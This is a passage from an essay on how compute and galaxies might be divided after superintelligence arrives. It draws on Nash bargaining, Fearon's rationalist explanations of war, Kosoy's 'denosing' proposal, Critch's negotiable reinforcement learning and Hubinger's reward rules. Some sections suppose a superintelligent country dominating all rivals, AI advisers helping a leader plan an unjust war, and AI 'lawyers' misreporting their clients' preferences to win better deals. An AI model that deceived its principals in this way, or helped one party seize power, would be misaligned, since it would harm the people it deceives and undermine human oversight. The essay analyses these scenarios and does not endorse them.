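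If the factions were equally likely to win, each could expect 40 from a fight, and the division would be 50 to 50. With linear preferences, the first party's share is (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) ÷ 2, so the shares are equal only when the two sides' alternatives are equally good or equally bad. In the table, the stronger faction's chance of winning stays at 70%, and only the amount a fight would destroy changes.

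| Units destroyed by fighting | Stronger faction's disagreement point | Weaker faction's disagreement point | Nash division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 to 30 |
| 20 | 56 | 24 | 66 to 34 |
| 60 | 28 | 12 | 58 to 42 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 |

A faction that would probably lose a war can thus get half if the war would destroy everything at stake. This depends on both sides having something to lose. If the stronger faction would lose nothing by fighting, while the weaker would lose 20 units' worth of its other possessions whether it won or not, the disagreement points would be 70 and 10, and the division would be 80 to 20. The pace of AI progress would help determine which case applied.

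The outcome also depends on how much each party values additional compute. Suppose a fight would destroy everything, and one party's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so four times as much compute is worth only twice as much to it. If the other party's satisfaction grows in proportion to its share, the Nash bargaining solution gives that second party two thirds of the compute. The first party gets most of what it wants from a small share, so it is less willing to risk losing that share for more. People who want to fill galaxies would therefore tend to get more compute than people who want long, comfortable lives, although the second group might hardly mind.

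### Nine people against one

The result also depends on who counts as a party. For example, ten people with linear preferences might have to divide 100 units, with nothing for anyone if they disagree, using the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Nine of them belong to a movement. If the movement bargains as one party, it gets 50 units, or about 5.6 per member, and the outsider gets the other 50. If all ten bargain separately, each gets 10 and the movement's members get 90 in total, although everyone's preferences and alternatives are the same in both cases.

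If the United States, China and the rest of the world bargained as three parties with equal disagreement points, Americans would get a third of everything, compared with about 4% in a bargain among 8 billion individuals.

Nine people could lose by joining forces to bargain with an outsider. Chae and Heidhues find in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that forming a coalition never benefits its members in what they call pure bargaining, where nobody can achieve anything until everyone agrees. It can help in other situations. For example, if the nine could build their own data centres without the outsider, joining forces would improve their disagreement point.

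One explanation of the Harsanyi paradox is that people who merge into a group give up their separate chances to make proposals and share a single one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, studies a procedure in which a group's chance of making the next proposal is proportional to its size. In a three-person example, two people who form a group are about 1% worse off if they share one right to propose, and nearly 3% better off if each keeps their own.

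*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) describes a family of rules between these extremes. A group of *c* people has bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, where α is at least 0. The movement of nine gets 50 units if α is 0, which counts groups equally, and 90 if α is 1, which counts people equally. If α is ½, the movement has three times the outsider's power and gets 75. The paper's conditions don't settle which value is right, so anyone designing an AI to divide compute by bargaining would have to choose one.

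In real talks, a group's internal rules may matter more than its size. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* models two groups that each have to ratify a treaty. A group's total share rises with the majority it requires for ratification, presumably because an offer has to please more people to pass. The share doesn't depend on how many members the group has. On this model, a country that needs two thirds of its legislature to approve a treaty on space would get more than one that needs a bare majority. A ruler who can sign alone might get a worse deal for the country than a divided parliament would.

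### Why power would count for more than numbers

Tomasik thinks the division would follow each side's chance of winning a fight for everything, and that this chance depends roughly on the side's money, technology, political support and cultural influence. Tomasik writes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even though most people feel that everyone deserves an equal say. This is a prediction, so Tomasik could value every creature's welfare equally and still expect a deal that gives some creatures' welfare more weight.

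The argument is strong for factions that can fight. If the stronger side in the worked example can expect 56 units from a war, it has no selfish reason to accept 50. Population size still matters to the extent that it produces power, but AI soldiers and workers would make a large population much less useful.

Expected growth matters as well as present strength, because a faction that expects to grow has a reason to wait. Tomasik compares this to the founders of a startup deciding whether to sell. The movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals is tiny now, but Tomasik expects it to grow and wouldn't compromise early in return for small concessions. A faction in decline has a reason to hurry. Weighting by power isn't always bad for the vulnerable. According to Tomasik, a compromise would give people who defend slavery today less than 1% of what they want, because their opponents are so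 much stronger.

A party can also get more than its chance of winning would suggest if what it wants is useful to the other side. Tomasik imagines one AI that wants only paperclips and a second, half as powerful, that wants only staples. The second would get a third of the resources if they were divided by power alone. But if it can make staples with paperclips inside them, it can offer to do so in return for a larger share, and both will be better off.

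Tomasik applies the Nash solution to a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who would remove habitats to prevent suffering. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning control of the future, and the welfarists have a 20% chance. Each side scores outcomes from 0 to 100, so their expected scores without a deal are 80 and 20. Both can do better by compromising because they care most about different animals. The ecologists might keep the large, majestic species and let the welfarists remove most of the insects. On the curve of possible compromises that Tomasik assumes, the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88, a gain of 8, and the welfarists about 34, a gain of 14.

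Some factions would rather gamble than compromise. Suppose a faction believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To it, a brain built from half the matter in the universe is worth a quarter as much as one built from all of it. A 50% chance of getting all the matter is therefore worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Even if fighting for it destroyed a fifth of the matter, the gamble would be worth 32% of the maximum value, compared with 25% for the compromise. Tomasik thinks such views are rare.

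### Why rational factions might still fight

Both sides lose something in any war, so both would be better off agreeing on its likely result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states don't always do this. In one example, two states divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each side between $31 and $69. More generally, suppose the first side would win with probability *p*, and fighting would bring losses of *c*ₐ to the first side and *c*ᵦ to the second, as fractions of what is at stake. Both then prefer any deal that gives the first side between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ of the total, as long as neither side enjoys risk for its own sake.

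Fearon finds two convincing reasons why the parties might still miss such a deal. One is that each side has *private information* about its strength or determination and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both states feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Telling each other the truth may not work. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence and knew more about how well its reformed army could fight. But Russia had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the war plan as proof would have made the plan less likely to work.

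AI makes it harder for states to judge a rival's strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, notes that satellites can be used to estimate how many data centres a country has, but not to find out which algorithms they run. A state could underestimate a rival that had not released its best model.

The other reason is that parties may be unable to *commit* to a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. The usual advice to cooperate as long as the other side does doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot can't retaliate.

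In the 100-unit example, suppose two equally strong factions know that whoever attacks first will win with probability 0.7. Each can expect 56 units from a surprise attack, so deterring both would take 112 units, but there are only 100. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, but even a smaller one leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

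A sudden change in relative power causes a similar problem. Suppose two factions are equally strong today, but one will soon have a superintelligence and a 99% chance of winning any later war. The other faction can expect 40 units if it fights now. If it waits, its disagreement point will fall to 0.8, and the Nash solution will give it 10.8. The leading faction would promise 50 units to avoid a war today, but once it had the superintelligence, it would have no selfish reason to hand over more than 10.8. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone could then dominate everyone else at over 50%. Rivals who believed this might attack first, even if they would have accepted a share of the wealth had they trusted the leader to deliver it.

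Fearon considers a third explanation, that some things can't be divided. He finds it weaker than the other two because parties can usually draw lots, take turns or pay each other. Distant galaxies would be especially easy to divide. Earth and the Sun could be harder, since there is only one of each and people may regard parts of them as sacred. Tomasik cites evidence that offering people money for something sacred makes them less willing to compromise, though they may trade it for something else they hold sacred.

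### What superintelligent advisers could change

If each faction had a superintelligent adviser, private information would probably cause fewer wars. The advisers could use an inspector like Bostrom and Shulman's to examine both sides' secrets and report only the odds of victory. A faction with a hidden weapon could demand a larger share on condition that the inspector confirmed the weapon existed. The advisers could also stage a very realistic simulated war, or a real one over 1% of the resources, and agree to let the result decide who gets the rest.

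None of these methods is certain to work. An adviser that is very good at detecting lies may face one that is equally good at telling them, and an inspector can examine only the computers it knows about. The forum essay warns that openness may even provoke a war, because a country that discovers how far ahead its rival is may decide to attack while it still can. Rational advisers might still fail to reach a deal, but a large and lasting disagreement about who would win seems much less likely between them than it was between Russia and Japan.

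Better advice helps much less with the commitment problem. Suppose two factions draw lots instead of fighting, and the stronger one loses the draw. It is still stronger, so it can refuse to accept the result and attack. A wise adviser to the weaker faction would predict this and advise against the lottery.

An AI that carries out the treaty itself might help, if it is built so that neither side can later change its instructions. The forum essay suggests a superintelligence whose constitution forbids it to help its own country disempower others, along with lie detectors good enough to show whether leaders mean to keep their promises. Human governments can't reliably bind their successors, but an AI might keep the same goals for a very long time. Superintelligent advisers might therefore solve the commitment problem more completely than any human institution has. But the factions would have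 to be able to check the AI's goals before one faction became too strong to need a treaty, and the advisers might arrive too late for that.

Distance adds another deadline for bargaining. Tomasik thinks the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. The factions could take separate regions, or every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of their values. With a mixture, no faction could gain by secretly settling more than its share. If every galaxy contained supporters of all the factions, they could also monitor each other locally instead of waiting millions of years for news.

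Fearon's analysis leaves out wars that leaders start because other people will suffer the consequences. An adviser that obeyed such a leader would presumably help plan the war.

### Bargains that an AI works out for people

An aligned AI might calculate what people would agree to and act on the answer, without waiting for them to negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational people would reach with unlimited time and information. It suggests that the ideal agreement could be defined as the one that maximizes the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would have without cooperation. Finding this agreement exactly would usually take too many resources, so the AI would choose among less demanding methods, such as simulating a negotiation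 or following a rule that people settled on earlier. It would pick the method with the highest expected benefit after accounting for the resources it uses.

For everyday decisions, a simple rule would often do. Levine and colleagues think that bringing real people together to bargain is especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. Dividing the universe is surely such a situation, and so much would be at stake that almost any amount of calculation would be worthwhile.

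In a real negotiation, the disagreement point depends on what the parties could do to each other, but in a simulated one, the designers choose it. If they give the AI the real odds of victory from the worked example, it will divide the compute 66 to 34, whereas if they tell it to assume that both factions would get nothing without a deal, the split will be 50 to 50.

A seemingly neutral assumption about what people would own without an agreement can greatly change the bargain. If the designers assume that everyone would keep the property they have today, nearly the whole reachable universe counts as a gain, because almost nobody owns anything beyond the Earth. People with linear preferences would then split it almost equally. But if the designers start from the property people would have after another century of unregulated growth, a few owners might already hold most of the galaxies, and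 they would keep them under the bargain.

Designers can therefore protect people who would do badly in real talks, but strong factions may not accept the result. A faction that expects 56 units from a war would lose by accepting a calculated bargain that gives it 50. It might accept if the AI were already powerful enough to prevent the war, or if it had agreed to the method before it knew it would be the stronger faction. Otherwise, a calculated bargain can help the weak only if it still gives the strong at least what they expect from a war.

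### Threats and enemies

Bargaining rewards threats. Under the formula for linear preferences, a party gains half a unit for every unit by which it lowers the other side's disagreement point. Suppose a faction spends 5 of its own units on a weapon that would leave its rival 15 units worse off if the talks failed. The faction's share of the 100 units rises by 7.5, so it gains a net 2.5 units even if it never uses the weapon.

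Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposes a calculated bargain that would remove this incentive. The AI would bargain on behalf of everyone alive when it is launched, and the disagreement point would be that everyone dies. Kosoy considers this a natural choice, assuming an unaligned AI would otherwise kill everybody. This disagreement point also means nobody can improve their position by building weapons.

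Hostile preferences would still be a problem. Suppose Ann's life can be worth anything from 0, no better than death, to 100. She has 99 enemies who dislike her being happy, though they don't need anything she has. Each enemy's life is worth 100 minus half a point for every point of Ann's. The Nash solution maximizes the product of all 100 people's gains, which happens when Ann's life is worth 2 and each enemy's is worth 99. Ann is slightly better off than if she were dead, so this counts as a gain for her under the formula.

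*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a different solution, which gives each of two parties the same fraction of the most it could gain. Applied to all 100 people, this rule would give Ann and each of her enemies about 67. Kosoy prefers it to Nash's solution for this reason, but Ann would still lose a third of her happiness because other people dislike her.

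Kosoy's fuller proposal has two stages. In the first, the AI changes each person's preferences so that they ignore what happens to anyone else. It does this by assuming that everyone else's experiences are already exactly as that person wants. Kosoy calls this step "denosing", since it takes people's noses out of other people's business. The AI then works out a bargain using these altered preferences, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. Ann's enemies have nothing to gain from hurting her at this stage, so she gets a life worth 100.

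In the second stage, the AI restores everybody's real preferences and bargains again, with the result of the first stage as the disagreement point. Ann starts from 100, and her enemies start from 50 because they mind that she is happy. They can still offer her something in return for a change, but they can't make her worse off without her consent. If two people each have something in their private worlds that the other finds horrible, and neither cares much about keeping their own, they can agree to remove both.

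One remaining problem is that someone might want to watch a perfect simulation of Ann suffering. The suffering would then be part of that person's own experience, so the first stage wouldn't remove it. Kosoy hopes that a better mathematical definition could rule this out, but hasn't found one. Another problem is that someone might think extinction is better than any future on offer. No deal could then benefit everyone, and the calculation would fail. Kosoy would disregard more of such a person's preferences, which seems necessary but could also mean ignoring people's reasonable fears about future suffering.

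People would also have reasons to lie about what they want. Kosoy suggests giving everyone an AI lawyer that bargains for them as well as possible, so that clever negotiators have no advantage. But a lawyer could claim that a good life would be worse than death for its client, to try to get something better. If enough lawyers did this, there might be no agreement that they would all admit to preferring. Reading people's preferences directly from their brains would avoid the problem, if people were willing to allow it.

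### Owners who disagree about the future

The parties might disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies a machine that two parties build to act for both of them. Critch proves that when the parties have different beliefs, giving each party's wishes a fixed weight, such as one half, can leave them with a worse deal than they could have had, as each of them judges it at the start.

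An efficient machine (one that can't help either party without hurting the other) has to adjust the weights as it learns. Each party *j* begins with a weight *w*ⱼ, and its weight at any later time is proportional to

*w*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ(what the machine has observed, given what it has done)

where *P*ⱼ is the probability that party *j*'s original beliefs gave to those observations. At each step, the machine estimates how good an action would be for each party using that party's own beliefs, multiplies the estimates by the current weights and chooses the action with the highest total. A party whose predictions come true gets more influence over everything the machine does afterwards.

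In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. Alice therefore gets the whole cake, and Bob would have got it if the robot had seen green.

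Beforehand, both prefer this arrangement to an even split, because each expects to win nine times out of ten, which is worth 27, and an even split is worth only 20. They have effectively made a bet. A machine with fixed weights can't make the bet for them, because its weights don't depend on who was right.

Small differences in belief can lead to large differences in influence. Suppose one faction thinks a certain kind of event happens 60% of the time and another thinks it happens 50% of the time. If the event happens in 60 of 100 cases the machine observes, the first faction's weight grows by a factor of about 7.5 relative to the second's. If they began with equal influence, they would now have 88% and 12%. If both valued compute logarithmically, the machine would divide the remaining compute in those proportions. An equal-share rule that gave people equal weights in such a machine, instead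 of equal amounts of compute, could therefore lead to very unequal shares without anyone breaking the rules. AI companies would probably do well, since they know more about what AI is going to do than most of the people they would be betting against.

This kind of efficiency may not be desirable, because Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each of them and the even split is worth 20, so the machine has made both worse off on average by acting on their mistaken beliefs. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. With superintelligent advisers, they might share their evidence and end up with the same beliefs, and then the theorem implies that the weights would not change.

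The theorem also doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. A machine that gives Alice everything and ignores Bob is efficient in Critch's sense. Choosing the weights is itself a bargaining problem, and Critch notes that each party might exaggerate how well it could do without a deal, or misreport its beliefs. The party that loses its bets will also wish it could leave the agreement, and the commitment problem returns if that party still has an army.

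### Those with nothing to bargain with

A party that is sure to lose a war can still get something from a deal if it can make the war destructive. In the 100-unit example, a faction with no chance of winning would get 10 units if fighting destroyed 20. If it couldn't resist at all, it would get nothing, because fighting would destroy nothing. Animals and people who haven't been born yet are in this position. Most people alive today could end up in it too if AI took over all the work and all the fighting.

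In a real bargain, groups that aren't parties get only what some party wants for them. In Tomasik's example, the animal welfarists have a fifth of the power and achieve about a third of what they want. The animals themselves aren't a party, so they depend on the welfarists to understand their interests, and couldn't object if the welfarists were wrong about which wild lives are worth living.

A calculated bargain could include animals directly, and this would take very little energy. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time. Even if each needed 100 watts for an excellent life, together they would use about one part in 200 trillion of the Sun's output. But the designers, or whoever can overrule them, would have to want to include animals. Kosoy's proposal counts only people who are alive when the AI starts, partly because nobody else's consent is needed to launch it. It gives weight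 to animals and future people only to the extent that present people care about them.

Kosoy considers it enough that most people want future generations to do well. But if 90% of people want to give newcomers a place in later decisions and 10% refuse to give up any of their own influence, the 10% would keep roughly a tenth of the power forever. Kosoy accepts this in exchange for their agreement, and thinks the alternatives may be worse.

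Giving future people seats at the start is harder than giving them to chickens, because the number of future people depends on how the bargain divides compute. The designers can't know how many seats to provide until the bargaining is over. They could avoid this problem by setting aside a fixed part of the universe for future people before the talks begin, but the factions with the power to claim it would first have to agree to leave it alone.

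## Shares as a reward for bringing superintelligence about safely

The rule people expect for dividing compute can change what they do before there is any to divide. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a flaw that would take six months to fix. If the owners of the first superintelligence will get most of the galaxies, reporting the flaw could cost the engineer a fortune in stock, because a rival might finish first. The engineer would lose nothing by the delay if everyone were going to get the same share whoever finished first, and would be more likely to survive to receive that share. So it makes sense to judge a rule partly by what it encourages people to do now.

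The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares four rules on this basis in a forum post. He thinks the obvious approach, asking the aligned superintelligence how to divide resources, is essentially right. But its answer can influence people beforehand only if they try to predict it.

### Four rules and what they encourage

One rule gives people resources in proportion to what they already control, especially the AIs they control. This could result from ordinary property rights or from a bargain based on what each party could win in a fight. Hubinger thinks it would be a moral catastrophe if the winners used their resources badly, and wouldn't call AIs that produced this outcome aligned. The rule would also lead people to prioritize controlling AIs over making them safe.

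For example, suppose a company has a 50% chance of surviving the transition along with everybody else, and expects 10% of the universe if it does. Spending $1 billion on chips would raise its share to 12%, while spending it on safety would raise the chance of survival to 55%. The chips would increase the company's expected share from 5% to 6%, and the safety work would increase it to only 5.5%. Owners with linear preferences would buy the chips, unless they cared enough about staying alive to make up the difference. But the safety work would give the world a billion more galaxies on average, while the chips would only take galaxies from other people.

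Hubinger often sees people thinking this way, and hopes they would do it less if it were clear that such a division should never happen. That may work on employees and investors, but it is less likely to work on someone who expects to command the superintelligence and choose the rule. Greed may also not be the main motive. *AI 2040* guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger and carry on "perhaps because they think they are the lesser evil" compared with their rivals. A rule would change their minds only if it convinced them that a rival who built superintelligence first wouldn't gain control.

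Hubinger also rejects equal division among everyone now alive, because it would make present people oligarchs over everyone born later and could lock in present values. It would also encourage people to spread their ideals as widely as possible and to create more people who share them, since a movement that grew from 1% to 2% of humanity would get 400 million galaxies instead of 200 million.

One commenter replied that superintelligence will arrive too soon for a race to have children to matter much. This seems right, and winning converts is a far less dangerous way to compete than building AI quickly. The commenter also defended giving everything to the present generation, since anyone who wants to help future people can do so from their own share. Someone else objected that people who didn't know whether they would be born early or late would never agree to that. The first commenter saw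 no reason to imagine such ignorance, because later people may be so modified that nobody alive today could have been one of them.

Equal shares have an advantage that Hubinger doesn't discuss. If each owner's share in the example is two and a half galaxies whatever their company does, the chips don't increase that share, but the safety work still makes the owners more likely to receive it.

A third rule leaves all resources under the control of the aligned AI, which uses them to do the most good without favouring people who already exist. This is close to Hubinger's ideal, but Hubinger thinks it creates neither good nor bad incentives, and people alive today might refuse to agree to it. A commenter pointed out that it could create bad incentives, because selfish people would have strong reason to prevent the AI from being built if it might take existing people apart to make room for happier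 minds. A guaranteed minimum for everyone alive would remove much of this fear and use only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources.

The last rule divides resources according to how much good each person did beforehand, as judged in hindsight. Hubinger likens it to a retroactive impact certificate, which lets a funder buy the credit for a good deed once its results are known. Hubinger thinks this rule creates the best incentives, but it could still turn out very badly, because someone who did a lot of good may not keep doing it. For example, the person who discovered how to align superintelligence might use their share to fill a million galaxies with statues.

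Hubinger would prefer some mixture of letting the AI do the most good and rewarding people for past good deeds, but expects a superintelligence to think of something better. As one commenter put it, doing the most good is the aim, and the rewards are part of what it takes to achieve it, much like wages.

Hubinger also argues that division by control and equal division would each require alignment to succeed only partly, in what the post calls "a very narrow band". Hubinger concludes that self-interested people should worry first about surviving, and then expect their share to depend on the good they did. This argument relies on a demanding idea of alignment. An AI that faithfully enforced existing property law could be doing exactly what its makers intended, and that possibility is not especially narrow. A selfish person therefore has less reason to expect a reward for doing good than Hubinger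 suggests.

### Gambling for the credit

Rewarding results can encourage people to take terrible risks. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagines someone choosing between two plans. The first has a 90% chance of killing everybody and a 10% chance that this person saves the world. The second has an 85% chance of killing everybody and a 15% chance that someone else saves the world. The first plan would kill 400 million more people on average, but only it could earn this person the reward.

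If the person has linear preferences and ignores the value of staying alive, the first plan is better for them whenever the saviour's share is more than one and a half times a bystander's. If bystanders get two and a half galaxies, a saviour's share of four would be enough. The commenter thinks the people most likely to choose the first plan are selfish, reckless and hungry for power, especially if they want something very different from what most people want.

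People with logarithmic utility would behave much better. To them, an equal share of the universe is worth about 111 doublings of today's resources, and the whole universe is worth about 144. A 10% chance of owning everything is therefore worth 14.4 doublings, less than the 16.7 from a 15% chance of an equal share. No reward could tempt them to gamble as long as bystanders get equal shares. Unfortunately, enormous rewards most strongly motivate people with linear preferences, who are also the most willing to gamble.

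A related problem is that if rewards can never fall below zero, someone whose plan might do great good or great harm has a reason to try it, because at worst they get nothing. The commenter doubted that anything short of terrible punishments for recklessness could give people ideal incentives. Another participant objected that nobody should ever set out to make someone's life as bad as possible, and suggested giving everyone one unit of influence, which would shrink the more they endangered the world. Someone whose actions destroyed the world in two thirds of possible timelines would keep a third of a unit.

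This wouldn't necessarily deter the gambler. Whether a method of training AI is safe may be like whether a large number is prime, which has the same answer in every timeline. If so, and a method that someone gave a 20% chance of working does work, they will have saved the world in nearly all timelines and will seem to have endangered hardly anyone. To discourage the gamble, the AI would have to judge people by what they had good reason to believe at the time. Judging them by their own confidence would reward overconfidence, because people who were wrongly sure of their plans would seem to have taken no risk.

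The commenter also suggested a fairly low cap on rewards, so that saving the world would earn about the same as being in the most helpful 1% of people. This is a better idea than punishment. That 1% is 80 million people, and many people could join it by helping with somebody else's safer plan. The cap would give people less reason to make huge sacrifices, but those who make them are often trying to protect others rather than earn a prize.

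### A deal nobody signed

Jacob Cannell goes further than Hubinger and claims that even an aligned superintelligence needs to reward those who contributed most to its creation. In Cannell's view, future entities, corporations as well as AIs, trade with the past to ensure that they come into existence.

The difficulty is that the AI would hand out the shares after the work was finished. By then, nothing it does can affect whether it is created, and it will have made no promises. Cannell's argument must therefore also assume that an agent can have a reason to honour a deal that nobody explicitly made.

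The puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker shows why someone might accept this premise. A man without any cash is dying in the desert. A driver who is excellent at reading faces will take him to town only if he will pay $100 when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. But the driver leaves behind anyone who wouldn't pay, so people disposed to pay do better than those who aren't. An AI that reasons this way might reward its creators because its disposition to do so helped bring it into existence.

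This reasoning applies only if people today can predict whether the AI will reward them. The driver can see the hitchhiker's face, but AI developers can only guess at the choices of a system they haven't built. If they would expect a reward whether or not the AI was going to give one, it would lose nothing by keeping the galaxies. Their work must also depend on the expected reward. Many of them would probably do the same work for a salary, out of curiosity or because they fear a rival, and this reasoning gives an AI no reason to reward help it would have received anyway.

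The AI must also care about having been created. An AI that wants only what is good for humanity might not care whether people built it or another equally good system. It might wish they had built it five years later, after more safety work. The same reasoning would then lead it to reward the people who slowed its creation, and perhaps to give nothing to those who hurried it. Cannell's argument supports rewarding contributions to a good outcome much better than rewarding contributions to the AI.

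The comparison with corporations doesn't establish the premise either. Founders and early employees usually get stock because of contracts they signed beforehand. Companies don't give shares to the founders' schoolteachers, even though some of those companies wouldn't exist without them. AI developers could likewise write rewards into the system's instructions, and it would then distribute shares because they told it to. This would be much more reliable than hoping the AI accepts an unusual theory of rational choice, provided that outsiders can check the instructions.

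Such rewards need not reduce everyone else's share by much. If 100,000 people each received 1,000 galaxies, together they would hold half a per cent of the total.

### A tenth for the altruists

According to the July 2026 reply to its epilogue, *AI 2040* proposes giving 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. That would be 2 billion galaxies. If the 80 million most helpful people divided them equally, each would get 25, ten times what each person would get if all resources were split equally among everyone. If only 10,000 people qualified, each would get 200,000, and people would be much more tempted to gamble for a place among them.

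A prize like this might reduce the maneuvering for advantage that the scenario's supplement on space warns about. Rules for settling space could later set off a similar scramble. Forethought worries that if settlers may keep whatever they can seize and defend, the future may belong to those with "locust" values, who aim only to acquire and consume.

The July 2026 reply predicts jockeying anyway, because the epilogue lets old wealth buy galaxies. It argues that people who expect to keep whatever they hold when "the music stops" will take reckless bets, cut corners on safety and fight anything that delays their payday. It cites online talk of escaping "the permanent underclass" as an early sign of this. According to the reply, a prize for altruism probably wouldn't help much, because people facing permanent inequality would rather accumulate wealth than be good and hope for a reward. The reply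 also describes the prize as one of the least likely parts of the scenario.

The reply's other objection is that people could easily game such a scheme. If it rewarded charitable donations, for instance, friends could set up charities and donate to each other's. A superintelligence that examined the evidence afterwards would catch such tricks more easily than a committee could. It could also reward people for how much their actions helped, or could reasonably have been expected to help, instead of counting donations.

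Even an excellent judge can't guide people who wrongly predict its verdict. Those who want to build superintelligence quickly to cure diseases and those who want to stop it to prevent extinction can each believe they are the altruists. The promise of galaxies might make both groups work harder without making either more likely to be right. Whoever instructs the AI could also define altruism as loyalty to themselves. Prizes are therefore most useful for conduct that nearly everyone can recognise in advance as helpful, such as reporting a dangerous flaw or sharing a safety discovery with competitors.

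### What a galaxy costs today

If wealth can buy galaxies, it is possible to estimate how much someone would have to invest now to afford one. The researcher Thomas Kwa gives a range of $250 to $25,000 for an average galaxy, and calls this a weakly held guess. Kwa starts from world assets of about $500 trillion in early 2026, of which $260 trillion is investable, and 20 billion reachable galaxies. If people eventually spend a fraction *f* of all wealth on galaxies, and everyone's investments grow at the same rate until then, the amount to invest today is

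*f* × $500 trillion ÷ 20 billion = *f* × $25,000

The growth rate doesn't appear in the formula because growth raises the price of a galaxy and the value of the investment by the same factor. The table applies the formula to one galaxy, to a millionth of the reachable universe (20,000 galaxies), and to an investment of $62,500, the average wealth per person.

| Wealth spent on galaxies | Cost of one galaxy | Cost of a millionth of the universe | Galaxies for $62,500 |
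|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all assets | $250 | $5 million | 250 |
| All investable assets | $13,000 | $260 million | 4.8 |
| All assets | $25,000 | $500 million | 2.5 |

Kwa's lower limit is political. If galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's wealth, whoever held power 1,000 years later would probably declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes. Kwa expects the price to fall between the limits because some people would value a distant galaxy as much as a near one, while others would hardly want either. *If the stars were given out today* considers a similar division by present wealth, with 100 billion stars in each galaxy. On that assumption, a dollar would buy 4 million stars at Kwa's highest price.

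The estimate depends heavily on ordinary people's investments keeping pace with the world's total wealth. Kwa accepts that they might not, in which case the very rich or AIs could own so much that few people would get even one galaxy. A commenter warned that companies would dilute today's shareholders over astronomical periods by issuing new stock. If dilution took 1% of an investor's stake every year for 500 years, the investor would need to start with about 150 times as much, and a $250 galaxy would cost $38,000.

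Another commenter argued that capital earns large returns today because production needs it, and that this may stop being true once advanced machines can build almost anything from raw materials. Someone replied that factions controlling more of the solar system's matter and energy could still turn them into military power. This is a reason to expect powerful owners to stay powerful, but it gives little reassurance to a person with $250 in an index fund. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that OpenAI shares will soon buy moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about the future. These doubts are serious enough that Kwa's figures are better read as estimates of the price if property rights survive than as a forecast.

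People who accept the figures may still draw opposite conclusions. A commenter independently estimated that a millionth of the universe would cost about $20 million invested well today, or $1,000 per galaxy, but advised altruists who care about the scale of their impact against saving up for galaxies, because the best donations would do about 100 times as much good. A $20 million donation that works by preventing extinction would have to lower the risk by one in 10,000 to do that much good, but it would still be better than buying galaxies if it lowered the risk by more than one in a million.

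Selfish people have a reason to buy galaxies rather than donate. At the commenter's prices, $62,500 buys about 62 galaxies. Donating it does as much good as 6,250 galaxies, but that benefit is shared among 8 billion people, so each gets less than a millionth of a galaxy's worth. The donation would also lower the donor's own risk of dying by about one in 3 million, but few people would pay $62,500 for that.

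Many investors would instead buy stock in whichever AI company they expected to win, and then oppose policies that let its rivals catch up. *AI 2040* recommends such a policy, under which public research allows dozens of companies to reach the frontier. Its plan would therefore have more support if investors didn't expect to get galaxies for their stock.

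## How the speed and concentration of AI progress change the answer

Letting dozens of companies reach the frontier would lower the price of the leader's stock and change who gets to divide compute. A company or government that is far ahead when superintelligence arrives may be able to impose whatever division it likes, but if ten groups develop it at about the same time, they will probably have to agree on a division or fight.

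How compute would be distributed depends partly on how quickly AI capabilities grow (speed) and partly on how few groups stay near the frontier (concentration). Either can change without the other. Very fast progress could still reach many groups if researchers published their methods or spies stole them, and slow progress could stay with two or three companies if nobody else could afford to train a leading model.

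| | Concentrated | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Whoever operates the leading AI decides, perhaps within months. They may order equal shares, keep nearly everything or leave the question to the AI. | Many groups become powerful at about the same time. They make hurried deals, or each takes what it can reach and defends it. |
| **Slow** | A few governments or companies negotiate a treaty and have years to check that the others are keeping it. Everyone else gets what the negotiators want them to have. | Legislatures, courts, markets and international talks shape the division. Existing property carries over unless voters or a treaty change it. |

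Fast progress spread across many groups may well be the most dangerous case. Each group has reason to fear that another will pull ahead next month, and there is little time to set up the inspections that would reassure it.

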